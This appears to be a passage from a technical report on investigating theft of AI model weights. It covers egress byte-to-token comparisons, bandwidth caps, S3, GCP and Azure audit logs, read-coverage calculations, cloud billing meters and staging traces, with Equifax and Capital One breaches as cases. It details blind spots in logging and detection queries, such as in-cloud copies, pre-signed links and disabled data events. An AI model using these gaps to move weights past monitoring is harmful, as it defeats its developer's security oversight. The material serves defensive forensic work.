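Comparing bytes sent with tokens served can remove much of the normal variation. Tokens are the pieces of text a model produces, often a few characters long, and providers count them for billing. Suppose the gateway serves 200 billion tokens a day at 200 bytes each, most of which is the formatting around each piece of text. Traffic rises and falls with demand, but the number of bytes per token should stay fairly stable. If it varies by 0.5% a day, the unexplained daily variation is 0.2 TB instead of 2 TB, and the stolen checkpoint rises from 0.15 to 1.5 standard deviations of the 45-day total. That is still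 weak evidence. Comparing bytes with tokens for each destination gives much stronger evidence, because there is no obvious innocent explanation for sending 2 TB to a recipient that was billed for hardly any tokens.

This comparison can mislead if the response format changes, because that alters the number of bytes per token, so the investigator needs the dates of software releases. Byte counts also cannot reveal data hidden in the model's normal answers. To detect this, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose re-running a server's requests on a trusted machine and comparing the answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, pool the weak evidence from many such comparisons while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, provided that normal behaviour has not changed since calibration. A CUSUM test, by contrast,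 will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

Separating networks by function helps more than any of these calculations, but the developer has to do it before the break-in. If the machines that store checkpoints share an exit with the public gateway, their traffic is a tiny part of a noisy total. If they have their own exit, their baseline is like the small training network's. Brown and colleagues recommend a similar division for inference, with the servers that hold the weights physically separate from those that assemble and send responses. The link between them then needs to carry only the model's output. If the networks weren't separate, an investigator can partly recreate the division by filtering flow records by source machine, as long as the records still have the original addresses.

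### Bandwidth caps as upper bounds

All the methods so far produce estimates. A bandwidth cap, which blocks outbound traffic above a fixed rate, sets a firm upper bound on how much could have been taken. A link's top speed also sets one, but the cap's is much lower. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. The bound is the daily cap multiplied by the number of days, and it requires no baseline and no assumption that days are independent. But the cap has to leave room for normal work, which limits how low the bound can be. On the small training network, a cap of 80 GB a day would be 3 standard deviations above the average. At that rate 2 TB takes at least 25 days, so an intruder with access for three weeks couldn't have taken the complete 16-bit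 checkpoint by that route without compressing it.

Over 45 days the bound is 3.6 TB, which is more than the checkpoint. Subtracting the 2.25 TB of normal traffic lowers it to 1.35 TB, but this lower bound again depends on measuring legitimate traffic correctly. A similar cap on the gateway would be 46 TB a day, which would leave 6 TB unused on an average day, enough for three copies of the checkpoint.

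The bound also depends on how consistently the cap was enforced. Investigators should check the configuration history of the device that enforced it, because an intruder with administrator access may have raised the limit, and staff may have exempted backups or certain destinations. The router's byte counters provide a good independent check, since a total above the cap on even one day means some traffic bypassed it.

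Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* made an early case for such caps, arguing they are relatively simple to enforce. The main objection is that customers need the model's output. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues respond that text compresses much better than weights, so a developer could compress the output and lower the cap. In their tests on chat data, a language model compressed text to 9% of its original size when adapted to the topic and 18% when not.

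Anthropic has adopted such caps to restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold model weights. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the security measures introduced with Claude Opus 4, calls these egress bandwidth controls "preliminary" and more experimental than the other measures. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until stealing weights before detection became very difficult, even for an attacker who had significantly compromised its systems in other ways. It also reported an immediate benefit, because setting up the controls forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. An investigator needs that knowledge to separate legitimate traffic from the rest. The document gives no figure for the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

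Stricter plans remove the outside connection altogether. Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no link to the internet, and described the bandwidth controls as a step in that direction. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers the highest of the five security levels in RAND's 2024 report, which is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. Designs for that level also rely on an air gap, and use encrypted physical media for transfers that exceed the bandwidth limits between secure areas. An investigation there would have to examine records of who handled the media.

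### Equifax, 2017

The theft from Equifax, an American credit reporting company, is a well-documented case of data leaving slowly without anyone noticing. *Data Protection* (2018), a report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), drew on documents from Equifax and its security consultant and on interviews with company officials. GAO did not independently verify Equifax's security controls or its later fixes.

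Attackers entered through a website where consumers disputed errors in their credit records. From 13 May 2017 they used it to reach other systems, where they found unencrypted passwords that gave them access to 48 more databases. Over about 76 days, they ran about 9,000 queries, some of which returned personal data, and sent the results out in small pieces over ordinary encrypted web connections.

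Equifax's device for inspecting network traffic was letting encrypted traffic through uninspected because a digital certificate it needed had expired about 10 months before the breach. On 29 July an administrator replaced the certificate during routine checks, inspection resumed, and the administrator soon recognised signs of an intrusion. Equifax blocked several internet addresses. According to the House Oversight Committee (2018), it then saw suspicious traffic from another address, which belonged to a German internet provider but was leased to a Chinese one, and took the website offline.

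Monitoring traffic volume might not have detected this theft. The attackers obtained data on at least 145.5 million people. At an assumed 1 KB per person, that is about 146 GB, or 1.9 GB a day. Transferring the 2 TB checkpoint over 45 days would take about 44 GB a day, 23 times as much. A slow theft of weights is therefore easier to detect by volume than a slow theft of personal records, if the network's normal outbound traffic is low enough for the increase to be noticeable.

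The attackers had not damaged or erased the logs on the affected systems, so Equifax could use them to work out what had been taken. The logs recorded the attackers' commands, including those that retrieved data. From 2 August to 2 October, Equifax, with the consultant's help, reconstructed the sequence of actions and identified the data that each one exposed. For a stolen checkpoint, the closest equivalent to these logs is the object store's record of which shards each account read.

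## Reconstructing checkpoint reads from storage audit logs

An object store's data-access logs can show which accounts read each shard of a checkpoint. An investigator can use them to calculate how much of the checkpoint each account read, which flow records cannot show. These logs are separate from the logs of administrative changes, such as creating a bucket or changing its permissions. Data-access logs often don't exist, because the large cloud providers write them only for customers who turn them on.

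### What one logged read contains

AWS's *Log format in CloudWatch Logs* includes a sample record from S3, the company's object store. In it, an identity called DataAnalystRole, connecting from the address 203.0.113.45, requested the file quarterly-summary.parquet on 29 April 2026. S3 returned status 200 (success) and sent 1,048,576 bytes. This matches the file size given in the record, so the read was complete.

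Some of these fields are easy to misread. The identity is the owner of the credentials, so a thief using a stolen key appears as the employee or program it belongs to. The source address is the last one the request had before it reached S3. According to AWS's *Identifying presigned requests*, requests that pass through a NAT gateway are logged with the gateway's address. Requests that use a gateway endpoint, a private route from the customer's network to S3, keep the address of the machine that sent them.

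Status 200 does not prove the whole file was delivered, because a server sends the code before the data and the connection can break afterwards. The investigator has to compare the bytes sent with the file size. Status 206 means the client asked for only part of the file.

### The main logs compared

AWS can record reads in two logs. CloudTrail, its general audit log, records them as data events, and S3's server access logs record web requests to a bucket.

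| | AWS CloudTrail data events | S3 server access logs | Google Cloud data-access logs | Azure Storage resource logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | No | No | No |
| Identity | Account or role, with details of the login session | Account or role only | Account, except for some browser downloads | Account, but not if the client used a shared key |
| Bytes sent | For some operations | Yes | Only in separate usage logs | Yes |
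| Byte range requested | No field | No field | No field described | No field |

CloudTrail's default settings can leave a developer unable to tell whether an intruder read a checkpoint. In cloudonaut's *AWS CloudTrail*, a blogger describes investigating leaked AWS credentials. CloudTrail showed that nobody had used them to change the infrastructure, but he couldn't tell whether anyone had downloaded sensitive files, because data event logging was off. CloudTrail's Event history lists recent administrative events and never includes object reads, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, so a search there will find no reads even if an intruder read every shard.

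The blogger attributes the default partly to price. *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2*, from AWS, lists a charge of $0.10 per 100,000 data events. A complete read of the hypothetical 2 TB checkpoint produces 400 events if the client requests whole shards and about 240,000 if it requests 8 MiB pieces. Logging the larger number would cost 24 cents. Logging reads of training data can cost much more because jobs read it constantly, so some customers log only certain buckets or operations. An investigator who finds that data events were on should therefore check which reads the filter included during the exposure window.

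S3's server access logs have the byte counts and file sizes, but AWS delivers them on a best-effort basis. AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* warns that a record may arrive late, twice or not at all, although loss and duplication are rare. S3 may also miss some requests in the first hour after a customer turns the logs on. CloudTrail usually delivers data events within five minutes. It also lets customers use digital signatures to check its log files for tampering, which server access logs do not support, according to AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3*. CloudTrail leaves out requests with invalid credentials, so the intruder's earliest failed attempts may appear only in the server access logs.

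An investigator with both AWS logs should take the identity from CloudTrail and the byte count from the server access logs, matching records by request ID. Google Cloud customers can also combine two logs. The usage logs, described in Google Cloud's *Usage logs & storage logs*, record the bytes sent, the object and the source address, but not the account, which is in the data-access logs. Investigators have to match these records by time, object and address, and the match may be ambiguous if several jobs read the same shard at once.

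Google's data-access logs also do not cover public objects, and they hide the account and address for some browser downloads, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*. They record metadata fetches as data reads, so an entry may mean only that someone looked up a shard's size.

Azure logs reads only after the customer creates a diagnostic setting for the storage account. The log record identifies a client that signs in with its own account. If the client uses the storage account's shared key instead, the record shows only that it had the key, and the source address is the best clue to the client's identity.

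### Calculating read coverage

AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 1* provides a query that adds up the bytes sent to each requester. This gives the volume of reads. Calculating coverage takes more steps:

1. List the checkpoint's objects with their exact sizes and versions. If the files no longer exist, the records of their upload may give the names and sizes.
2. For each identity, collect the successful reads of those objects, with status 200 or 206. Leave out bucket listings and HEAD requests, which return only metadata.
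3. Convert each read into a range from its first byte to its last.
4. Merge overlapping ranges within each object, which removes retries and repeated reads.
5. Add up the lengths of the merged ranges and divide by the total size of the checkpoint.

As a formula:

read coverage = Σ<sub>i</sub> u<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>i</sub> s<sub>i</sub>

Here s<sub>i</sub> is the size of object i, and u<sub>i</sub> is the number of different bytes that the identity read from it.

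Suppose an account reads the first 2 GB of a 5 GB shard, loses its connection, and reads the same 2 GB again. It then reads from 1.5 GB to 3 GB. The total read volume is 5.5 GB, more than the whole shard, but the merged range runs only from 0 to 3 GB, so coverage is 60%.

### When the byte range is missing

The third step is often impossible for partial reads because the logs omit the part of the request that specifies the byte range. In the forum question *How can I log byte-range information of Byte-Range fetches*, a user tested both AWS logs and found the range in neither. The reply suggested the bytes-sent field, which gives the length of a read but not its position. The question is about three years old, but the field list in AWS's *Amazon S3 server access log format* still has no range. Requests for a numbered part of a file are a partial exception because the part number appears in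 the URL, which S3 logs.

With only the bytes sent, coverage has a lower and an upper limit. For an object of size s and reads of b<sub>1</sub> to b<sub>n</sub> bytes,

max(b<sub>1</sub>, …, b<sub>n</sub>) ≤ bytes covered ≤ min(s, b<sub>1</sub> + … + b<sub>n</sub>)

The lower limit applies if the reads overlapped as much as possible, and the upper limit applies if they overlapped as little as possible. Two 3 GB reads from a 5 GB shard therefore covered between 3 and 5 GB. If a single read sent exactly as many bytes as the object contains, both limits equal the object's size and the coverage is complete.

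The limits are much less useful when a client fetches a file in small pieces, as many download programs do to save time. A 5 GB shard takes 596 pieces of 8 MiB and a last piece of 389,632 bytes. From these reads, the formula shows only that the client read between 8 MiB and 5 GB of the shard. The pattern is stronger evidence, because the 597 reads add up to the exact size of the file and the last one is the length left over after 596 full pieces. The likely explanation is one complete download, and a report should present this as an inference from the pattern. Retries would add extra pieces and make the total larger than the file.

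If the log has no byte counts, the investigator can list the shards an account opened and add up their sizes. The result is only an upper limit on coverage, because the client may have stopped reading after the first few bytes of each shard.

An intruder may use several accounts, so the investigator should also merge the ranges across all the accounts the intruder could have controlled. Adding the accounts' percentages would double-count any shards that more than one account read. For example, if one account read shards 1 to 312 of a 400-shard checkpoint (78%) and another read shards 281 to 400 (30%), together they read the whole checkpoint, with 32 shards read by both.

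### The 312 shards

In the invented example, the training bucket had data-access logs. During the 30 days that the flow records cover, a service account (an account for programs rather than people) made 330 complete reads of the 16-bit checkpoint's shards. Each was a status 200 read in which the bytes sent matched the file size. Of these, 18 repeated an earlier read, which leaves 312 different shards:

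312 × 5 GB = 1.56 TB

1.56 TB / 2 TB = 78%

The read volume is 1.65 TB, but the reads cover 78% of the checkpoint. If the log had no byte counts, an investigator could conclude only that the account opened 312 shards and read at most 78% of the checkpoint.

Lost log records are unlikely to explain the other 88 shards. Even if S3 had failed to deliver 1% of records, the log of a complete read of 400 shards would be missing only about four of them. Records might instead be lost in bursts, such as when a whole batch disappears. The investigator can check for this by looking for periods when records from every other account are missing too.

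The reads came from a machine inside the developer's network, so they do not show that any data left the company. The routers' unattributed egress over the same 30 days was equivalent to about 1.02 TB of file data. Unless the intruder compressed the data, at least 0.54 TB of what the account read did not leave through those routers in that period. It could have left by another route or at another time, or stayed on the machine.

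### Training restarts and evaluation jobs

Uncompromised systems routinely read entire checkpoints when a crashed training run restarts or an evaluation job begins. The service account in the example belongs to the evaluation system, so it had a legitimate reason to read the checkpoint. The table compares its reads of 312 shards with how the developer's normal jobs read checkpoints.

| Invented example | Training restart | Evaluation job | The 312 shards |
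|---|---|---|---|
| Files read | The 12 TB training checkpoint | All 400 shards of the 16-bit checkpoint | 312 of those 400 shards |
| Source | Many machines in the training cluster | Machines reserved for evaluation | One machine outside both groups |
| Duration | Minutes | Less than an hour | Several nights |
| Job scheduler | Records a restart | Records the job | Has no matching job |
| Afterwards | The run saves new checkpoints | The job saves test results | No saved output |

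A training restart is the easiest explanation to exclude, because it needs the optimizer state, which the 16-bit checkpoint lacks. An evaluation job needs every weight, so it would normally read all 400 shards. If the job failed halfway through loading, the scheduler should have recorded the failure, and engineers would probably have rerun the job.

A partial read can have an innocent explanation. If a machine already had 88 shards in a local cache from an earlier test, a new job would fetch only the other 312. The investigator can check the cache and ask whether an engineer ran a test outside the scheduler. If the cache does hold the missing shards, however, an intruder on that machine would have had access to the whole checkpoint.

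Evaluation jobs tend to read shards in the same order, with the same number of parallel connections and the same client software. Even without a scheduler record, an investigator can use the timing of reads and the name of the client software to compare a suspicious session with several known jobs on all three. The name is weak evidence alone, since the client can supply any name.

A match with a scheduled job doesn't rule out theft. The intruder may have started the job through the scheduler, or copied the files from a machine where a real job had loaded them. The investigator should ask the person named in the scheduler record whether they ran the job, then check whether the intruder had access to the machines it ran on.

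### Pre-signed links

A pre-signed link is a web address containing a signature made with someone's credentials. Anyone with the link can download the file until the link expires, without an account of their own. A client can create the signature on its own machine, so the object store logs nothing until somebody uses the link. The log then records the read under the identity that signed the link, with the source address of whoever used it.

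Both AWS logs record requests made with pre-signed links under the authentication type QueryString, while most other requests have AuthHeader. Some other requests are also marked QueryString, but a pre-signed link also has the parameter X-Amz-Expires, which gives its lifetime in seconds. The search should extend past the day the intruder was removed, because a link can still work if the developer has not revoked the credentials used to sign it.

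### Copies inside the cloud

When someone copies an object to another bucket, even an outsider's, the data moves over the cloud provider's own network and doesn't appear in the developer's flow records. The storage logs record the copy, but not always as an ordinary read. S3's server access logs contain two records for each copy, one for the read, named REST.COPY.OBJECT_GET, and one for the write. A search for REST.GET.OBJECT, the name for a normal download, would not find the read. Programs often copy large files in parts, which can produce other names, so it is safer to search for every operation with COPY in its name.

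CloudTrail searches can have the same problem. An AWS query for finding access by outside accounts covers only GetObject, PutObject and DeleteObject events, so it misses copies, which are logged as CopyObject events. The query also compares the requesting account with the account that received the log, so it would not flag an intruder who used the developer's own credentials, even to copy files to an outside bucket. The investigator therefore has to check the destination of every copy against a list of the developer's buckets.

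This is easier on Google Cloud, where clients usually copy objects with an operation called a rewrite. According to Google Cloud, the log entry for the read in a rewrite includes the name of the destination bucket.

A replication rule tells the object store to copy new objects to another bucket automatically. The provider makes the copies under a dedicated role, so the logs may show no reads by the intruder's account. The best evidence is the creation of the rule, an administrative change that CloudTrail logs by default. The investigator should list every rule that existed during the exposure window, including deleted ones, and find out which checkpoints the developer saved while each was active. A normal rule does not copy objects that existed before it, so copying an older checkpoint would have required a separate replication job.

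### Snapshots, caches and shared file systems

Some copies of a checkpoint are kept outside the object store, whose logs do not record reads of those copies. If a cloud machine has the weights on its disk, someone can snapshot the disk and share the snapshot with another account. AWS CloudTrail records both actions by default as administrative events. The owner's CloudTrail logs also record when another account copies a shared snapshot or creates a disk from it. These events identify the snapshot but not the files on it, so the investigator needs to know what the disk held when the snapshot was taken.

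Copying a checkpoint from a machine's local cache leaves even less evidence in central logs, because reading from local disk sends no request to the object store. The store's log still shows which machines loaded the complete checkpoint and when, so investigators know which machines to examine for traces of copying.

Training clusters often use a parallel file system, which spreads each file over many storage servers so that thousands of GPUs can read at once. Programs open the files as if they were on a local disk, without making a web request. Lustre, a widely used parallel file system, can log which user opened a file and from which machine, and can count the bytes each job read, but administrators must enable both functions beforehand. Because the byte counts are per job, they can show that a job read 2 TB but not that it read a particular checkpoint. That total would still stand out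 for a job that normally reads 50 GB.

### Capital One, 2019

Investigators can combine storage logs with outside evidence, as they did after the theft from Capital One, an American bank. The FBI described the reconstruction in a July 2019 criminal complaint against Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer. The complaint relies heavily on Capital One's account of its own logs. A jury convicted Thompson in 2022.

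Capital One learned of the theft after a stranger emailed the bank on 17 July 2019 about a file on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The file, dated 21 April, contained three commands and a list of more than 700 of the bank's storage folders. The first command obtained credentials for an account belonging to a web firewall, the second listed the folders visible to that account, and the third copied their contents. Capital One tested the commands and found that they worked.

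The bank then knew which account, operations and addresses to look for in its logs. It found connection attempts on 12 March from addresses belonging to a VPN service, which hides its users' own addresses. On 22 March someone used the firewall account to list the folders and copy files, including credit card applications. That account did not normally list folders, so the listing was suspicious regardless of how much data moved. The bank also found activity on 21 April, the date of the file.

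The copying command was a "sync", which copies everything in a folder. In an exercise in WithSecure's *Attack Detection Fundamentals 2021*, syncing a bucket with three files produced a listing in CloudTrail followed by three GetObject events, each naming one file. Syncing the invented checkpoint would produce a listing and at least 400 reads, enough to calculate the read coverage.

Because Capital One knew which files the thief had copied, it could work out whose data they contained. The complaint lists about 120,000 Social Security numbers and about 77,000 bank account numbers, among data from tens of millions of applications. The requests came from outside addresses, so a successful read was also evidence that the data had left the bank. In the invented example, the reads came from an internal machine, so the investigator needs separate evidence that the data left.

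The email came 117 days after the copying on 22 March. Capital One could reconstruct the theft because it still had the logs, but they had not led it to investigate earlier. Identifying Thompson depended on other evidence, including her online messages and the GitHub account, which carried her name. Agents who searched her home found storage devices with files that referred to Capital One.

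## Cloud bills as a second measure of data transfer

Cloud providers charge for data that leaves their networks, so they count it even if the customer never turned on any logs. Investigators can use these counts to check a total from flow records, or to fill in days when the flow records are gone. The counts don't include destination addresses, accounts or file names, so investigators can't use them to identify who made a transfer or what it contained.

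### What the provider counts

AWS reports data transfer to customers in three forms. The monthly bill groups all transfer charges under one heading and doesn't itemize them by resource, according to AWS's *Knowing the differences between Billing and Cost Explorer data*. Cost Explorer, a charting tool, can break usage down by day, service and operation. The Cost and Usage Report is the most detailed, with a separate line for each combination of product, usage type and operation. If the customer chose those options, each line can cover a single hour and name the bucket or machine.

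The usage type is a code for what AWS counted. These are the most useful for a suspected theft:

| Usage type, without its region prefix | What it measures |
|---|---|
| DataTransfer-Out-Bytes | Data sent to the internet |
| C3DataTransfer-Out-Bytes | Data sent from S3 to rented machines in the same region |
| AWS-Out-Bytes | Data sent to another region |
| CloudFront-Out-Bytes | Data sent to CloudFront, AWS's content delivery network |
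| Requests-Tier2 | Number of downloads and some other requests |

AWS doesn't charge for data that S3 sends to machines in the same region or to CloudFront, but it still lists the amounts in the usage report. If an investigator sorts the report by cost, these transfers will appear at the bottom, however large they are.

### Delays, corrections and retention

AWS updates the usage report one to three times a day. The figures are estimates until AWS issues the monthly invoice and adds an invoice number to each line, according to its *Viewing your finalized report*. Refunds, credits and support fees can still change the charges after that. Azure updates its billing data daily and Google Cloud several times a day, and both occasionally change figures for earlier periods, according to Cloudaware, a vendor of cloud management software. Investigators should therefore download the data again after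 the invoice arrives.

For about a day and a half in July 2026, AWS displayed wrong figures in its billing console and usage reports, according to The Stack. Some cost estimates ran to trillions, but others rose by believable amounts. iTnews' *Shocked AWS customers receive astronomical bill estimates* traced the error to a faulty update of the estimation software. Cloudability's *AWS* (2026), the incident log of a service that imports these reports, warned that usage figures might be wrong as well as costs, and reported a full recovery on 21 July. Anyone who saved a report during those days should replace it with a later version.

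Billing data usually outlasts network logs. Cost Explorer keeps 12 months of data by default, according to LevelBlue's *Amazon Web Services*, an article on using the tool in investigations. The usage report files stay in the customer's bucket until someone deletes them. If an intruder with enough access deletes or alters them, Cost Explorer provides a separate record for comparison.

A change in accounting can also restrict access to older billing data. Companies and resellers use AWS billing groups to show accounts their own prices instead of AWS's. Putting an account into one restricted its access to its earlier billing history until AWS removed this limit in June 2026 (AWS, 2026).

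### Why quantities matter more than money

Filebase's *AWS S3 Pricing in 2026* lists data sent to the internet at $0.09 per GB after the first 100 GB each month. A gigabyte on an AWS bill is 2<sup>30</sup> bytes, so 1.6 TB appears as 1,490 GB. Sending that much would cost about $134 without the free allowance. Heavy users pay lower rates.

Requests cost even less. Reading 312 of the invented checkpoint's 5 GB shards in 8 MiB pieces takes about 186,000 requests. Toor, of the storage company Cloudian, gives a price of $0.0004 per 1,000 requests, which makes the total about 7 cents.

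Spread over 45 days, $134 is $3 a day. A company that spends $1 million a month on cloud services spends $33,000 a day, so the theft would raise its costs by 0.01%. AWS offers a service that checks for unusual spending three times a day, but an increase that small would be indistinguishable from normal variation.

Discounts make cloud bills even harder to interpret. CURC's *View Billing Data*, a guide for researchers at the University of Colorado, describes a reseller that discounts most AWS services and waives the fee for some outbound traffic, so the university's invoices don't match the default figures in Cost Explorer. If a waiver covers all of a customer's outbound traffic, the theft of a terabyte of data adds nothing to the invoice.

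### Thefts that investigators measured from bills

The LevelBlue article describes a case in which the investigation firm Stroz Friedberg examined a bucket that its owner had accidentally made public. The bucket had no read logs, but Cost Explorer showed that 26.17 GB went to the internet on 16 May 2022, compared with a daily average of just under 1 GB. The bucket held just over 26 GB, so the firm inferred that someone had probably copied everything in it.

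The inference is reasonable, but repeated downloads of a few files could produce the same total. If about 1 GB of that day's traffic was normal, the excess was also slightly smaller than the bucket. LevelBlue suggests using the same comparison to test an extortionist's claim to have taken, say, 250 GB.

A cloud usage report is more helpful when investigators know which bucket the intruder used. *Leaked Environment Variables Allow Large-Scale Extortion Operation in Cloud Environments* (2024), by the security research team Unit 42, describes attackers who copied and deleted files from S3 buckets and left ransom notes. Their software requested the buckets' settings, and AWS logs those requests by default, so investigators could see which buckets it had visited. The usage report showed how many bytes were downloaded and deleted, in totals for each hour or longer. Unit 42 reports that it has successfully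 used this data to judge whether a theft was likely.

Billing data can be much less useful without figures for each bucket. In Cado Security's *Case Study Continued*, an intruder copied an 802-byte file to a new bucket that had no read logs. Cost Explorer showed about 200 MB leaving S3 for the internet that day, about 250,000 times the file's size. Cado Security could establish only that some data had left, and advised assuming it had been stolen. A usage report with bucket names might have shown how much came from the new bucket.

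None of the three cases involved model weights, and in each, something else had raised the alarm before anyone looked at the bill. Published cases in which a bill gave the first warning of a data theft are hard to find. This isn't surprising, since transferring 26.17 GB costs at most $2.36 at list prices.

### Reconciling the 1.6 TB

In the invented example, the developer runs the training network's routers as software on rented cloud machines, so the cloud provider also meters the traffic they send to the internet. The billing data goes back a year and, unlike the surviving flow records, includes days when the intruder was certainly absent.

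The investigator subtracts the volumes that known services recorded from each day's metered internet transfer. They can then compare the daily remainders during the exposure window with those from the previous 90 days. Traffic from network acknowledgements and forgotten services cancels out if it was about the same in both periods.

Over the 45 days, the metered transfer is 1.6 TB above this baseline. The remainder had a daily standard deviation of 12 GB in the earlier period, so if the days are independent, the 95% margin is

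1.96 × 12 GB × √45 × √(1 + 45/90) ≈ 0.2 TB

The last factor allows for error in the baseline itself. The excess is therefore between 1.4 and 1.8 TB.

The 312 shards in the storage logs total 1.56 TB. If the provider's meter includes packet headers, a copy of them would register as about 1.62 TB. Either figure fits the metered excess well, and an investigator might conclude that exactly those shards had left the network. The hourly lines in the usage report make it possible to check the dates:

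| Invented example | First 15 days | Last 30 days | All 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered transfer above baseline | 0.6 TB | 1.0 TB | 1.6 TB |
| Unattributed egress, without Ethernet overhead | No records | 1.06 TB | Unknown |
| The 312 shards, with packet headers | No logged reads | 1.62 TB | 1.62 TB |

For the last 30 days, the billing meter's measurements roughly match the routers'. The two results aren't fully independent, because both use the services' own logs to subtract legitimate traffic. But both suggest that the 312 shards could not all have left uncompressed in that period.

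The other 0.6 TB left before the first logged read of those shards, so it can't have come from those reads. It could have come from another copy of the model, other stolen files, or an unidentified legitimate job. The close match between 1.6 TB and the size of the 312 shards is at least partly a coincidence.

The bill is most useful for the 15 days without flow records, for which the only other limit on how much data could have left is the speed of the link. The metered excess, with its margin of 0.1 TB, lowers that limit to 0.7 TB, or 35% of the 16-bit checkpoint. For the full 45 days, the limit is 1.8 TB, or 90% of the checkpoint. A complete uncompressed copy of the checkpoint therefore did not leave the training network as metered internet traffic during that period, but the 1 TB serving copy could have.

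### Traffic that bills omit or list elsewhere

These limits apply only to traffic that the provider counts as internet transfer. If an outsider rents a machine in the same region and downloads a checkpoint to it, AWS charges nothing for the transfer. The bytes may appear only in the free traffic within the region, mixed with traffic from legitimate jobs loading models. Copying between two buckets in the same region also incurs no transfer charge.

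Traffic over a private line to the customer's offices has billing codes containing DataXfer-Out, according to AWS's *Understanding data transfer charges*. Traffic between connected private networks in different regions appears under AWS-Out-Bytes. CloudFront's deliveries to the internet can have the same code as ordinary internet transfer, in which case only the product column distinguishes them.

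AWS published a query for finding abnormal transfers that searches for any billing code containing DataTransfer-Out-Bytes, DataTransfer-Regional-Bytes or AWS-Out-Bytes. It would miss accelerated transfers, whose codes end in ABytes, and transfers over private lines. It could also match C3DataTransfer-Out-Bytes, which covers traffic that never left the region. The investigator should instead list every code in the report and classify each one.

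Adding up the lines on a bill can also overstate the total. AWS lists a transfer between regions twice, once as outgoing and once as incoming. If a client cancels a download, AWS also bills for data already on its way, so the metered amount can exceed what the client received.

A bucket's owner can set it so that whoever requests a file pays for the request and the transfer, and those charges then go to the requester instead of the owner. Investigators should check whether anyone changed this setting during the exposure window.

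A company-owned data centre has no cloud provider metering its traffic. Its internet carrier may charge for the 95th percentile of five-minute traffic readings, which ignores the busiest 5%, or 36 hours in a 30-day month. A 4.4-hour copy of the hypothetical checkpoint might not change the bill, so the investigator should ask the carrier for the underlying readings.

### Counting reads without read logs

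When a bucket's data-access logs are missing, as in the example's inference region, the investigator can check how many bytes the bucket sent within its region. If the developer's records list 40 server starts, and each one loaded the 2 TB checkpoint from the bucket, the bucket should have sent 80 TB. If the usage report lists 82 TB, some machine may have read one more complete copy. Failed loads and retries could also explain the difference, so the investigator should look for hours in which the bucket sent data but no server started.

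Monitoring metrics can provide similar totals. S3 reports the bytes downloaded from a bucket each minute, but only if the customer turned on request metrics beforehand. Azure automatically counts the outbound bytes of each storage account and keeps the figures for 93 days, although they include traffic that stays inside Azure. Google Cloud counts the bytes each bucket sends, broken down by operation.

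AWS also counts the bytes each rented machine sends. By default, it records them as five-minute totals, which it keeps for 63 days. The totals include traffic to other internal machines, so they can't prove that data left the network. But a machine that sent only 50 GB during the exposure window can't have sent out a 2 TB checkpoint, even if an intruder had full control of it.

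## Traces left on machines by copying and packing

A program can read a shard from the object store and send it out without saving it to disk, but this is often impractical with terabytes because a machine can usually read data much faster than it can send it to the internet. Suppose an intruder's machine reads the hypothetical 2 TB checkpoint at 10 Gbit/s and sends it out at 1 Gbit/s. When the machine finishes reading after 27 minutes, it has sent only 0.2 TB, and the other 1.8 TB is on a disk waiting to be sent.

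An intruder may also stage data because the machine that can read the checkpoint has no internet connection, or to pack the shards first. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Staged* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, adds that gathering data in one place reduces the number of connections to the intruder's servers. A related entry, *Archive Collected Data* (2020), covers compressing or encrypting files before sending them. Engineers also stage, compress and encrypt files, and *Data Staged* says preventive controls can't easily stop staging because it relies on normal system features.

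### What each trace proves

| Trace | What it proves | Innocent activity that looks the same | How long it lasts on a short-lived cloud machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden rise in disk use | Large files were there between two times | Loading a model, preparing a dataset | Weeks or months if a central system collects it |
| Archive files | Someone packed data on this machine | Backups, moving datasets | Until the disk is gone |
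| Remnants of deleted archives | Files with these names or sizes existed | Any clean-up job | Until the disk is gone, or sooner on a busy disk |
| File access and creation times | When a program read or created a file | Backups, virus scans | Until the disk is gone |
| Transfer-tool settings and history | Someone prepared to send data to a named destination | Engineers using the same tool | Until the disk is gone |
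| New bucket or volume | Someone created storage there | Routine projects | 90 days in AWS's Event history, even if the machine is gone |
| Unexplained processor load | Some program was working hard | Almost any job | As long as the disk-use history |
| Removable-drive event | A particular drive was connected | Repairs, dataset deliveries | Rare on rented machines, which customers can't physically reach |

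A rented machine may exist for only a few hours. On AWS, the fast local disks in many GPU machines lose their contents when the machine stops, and AWS by default deletes the system disk when the customer terminates the machine. Systems that automatically replace failed machines can therefore destroy evidence without anyone deciding to. Responders should cut a suspect machine off from the network but keep it running while they copy its disks. A cloud disk snapshot doesn't include the local disks, so responders have to copy those separately.

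### Turning a disk graph into a volume

Most companies monitor how full their disks are so that machines don't run out of space. The history gives a simple estimate:

size of the pile = used space after the files arrived − used space before

The times when disk use rose and fell show when the copied files were on the machine. Investigators can search the disk-use history of every machine in the company, including machines that nobody suspects yet.

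Older monitoring data often survives only as averages, which can understate how much data was briefly stored on a disk. If 1.5 TB sits on a disk for four hours, the daily average rises by only 0.25 TB. Packing can instead make the data look twice as large as it is, because the disk may hold the original files and the archive at the same time.

Archives give a second estimate. Programs that split an archive usually make every part the same size except the last, so

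total = (number of parts − 1) × part size + size of the last part

If the last part survives, its number gives the total number of parts, even if others are missing. If the program compressed the data, the parts' combined size is smaller than that of the original files. Investigators can measure the difference by packing a few of the developer's own shards with the same program and settings.

Processor load is much weaker evidence of volume. Compressing 1.5 TB at 100 MB/s would keep one processor core busy for about four hours, but on a machine with 100 cores that is only 1% of capacity.

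### The machine that read the 312 shards

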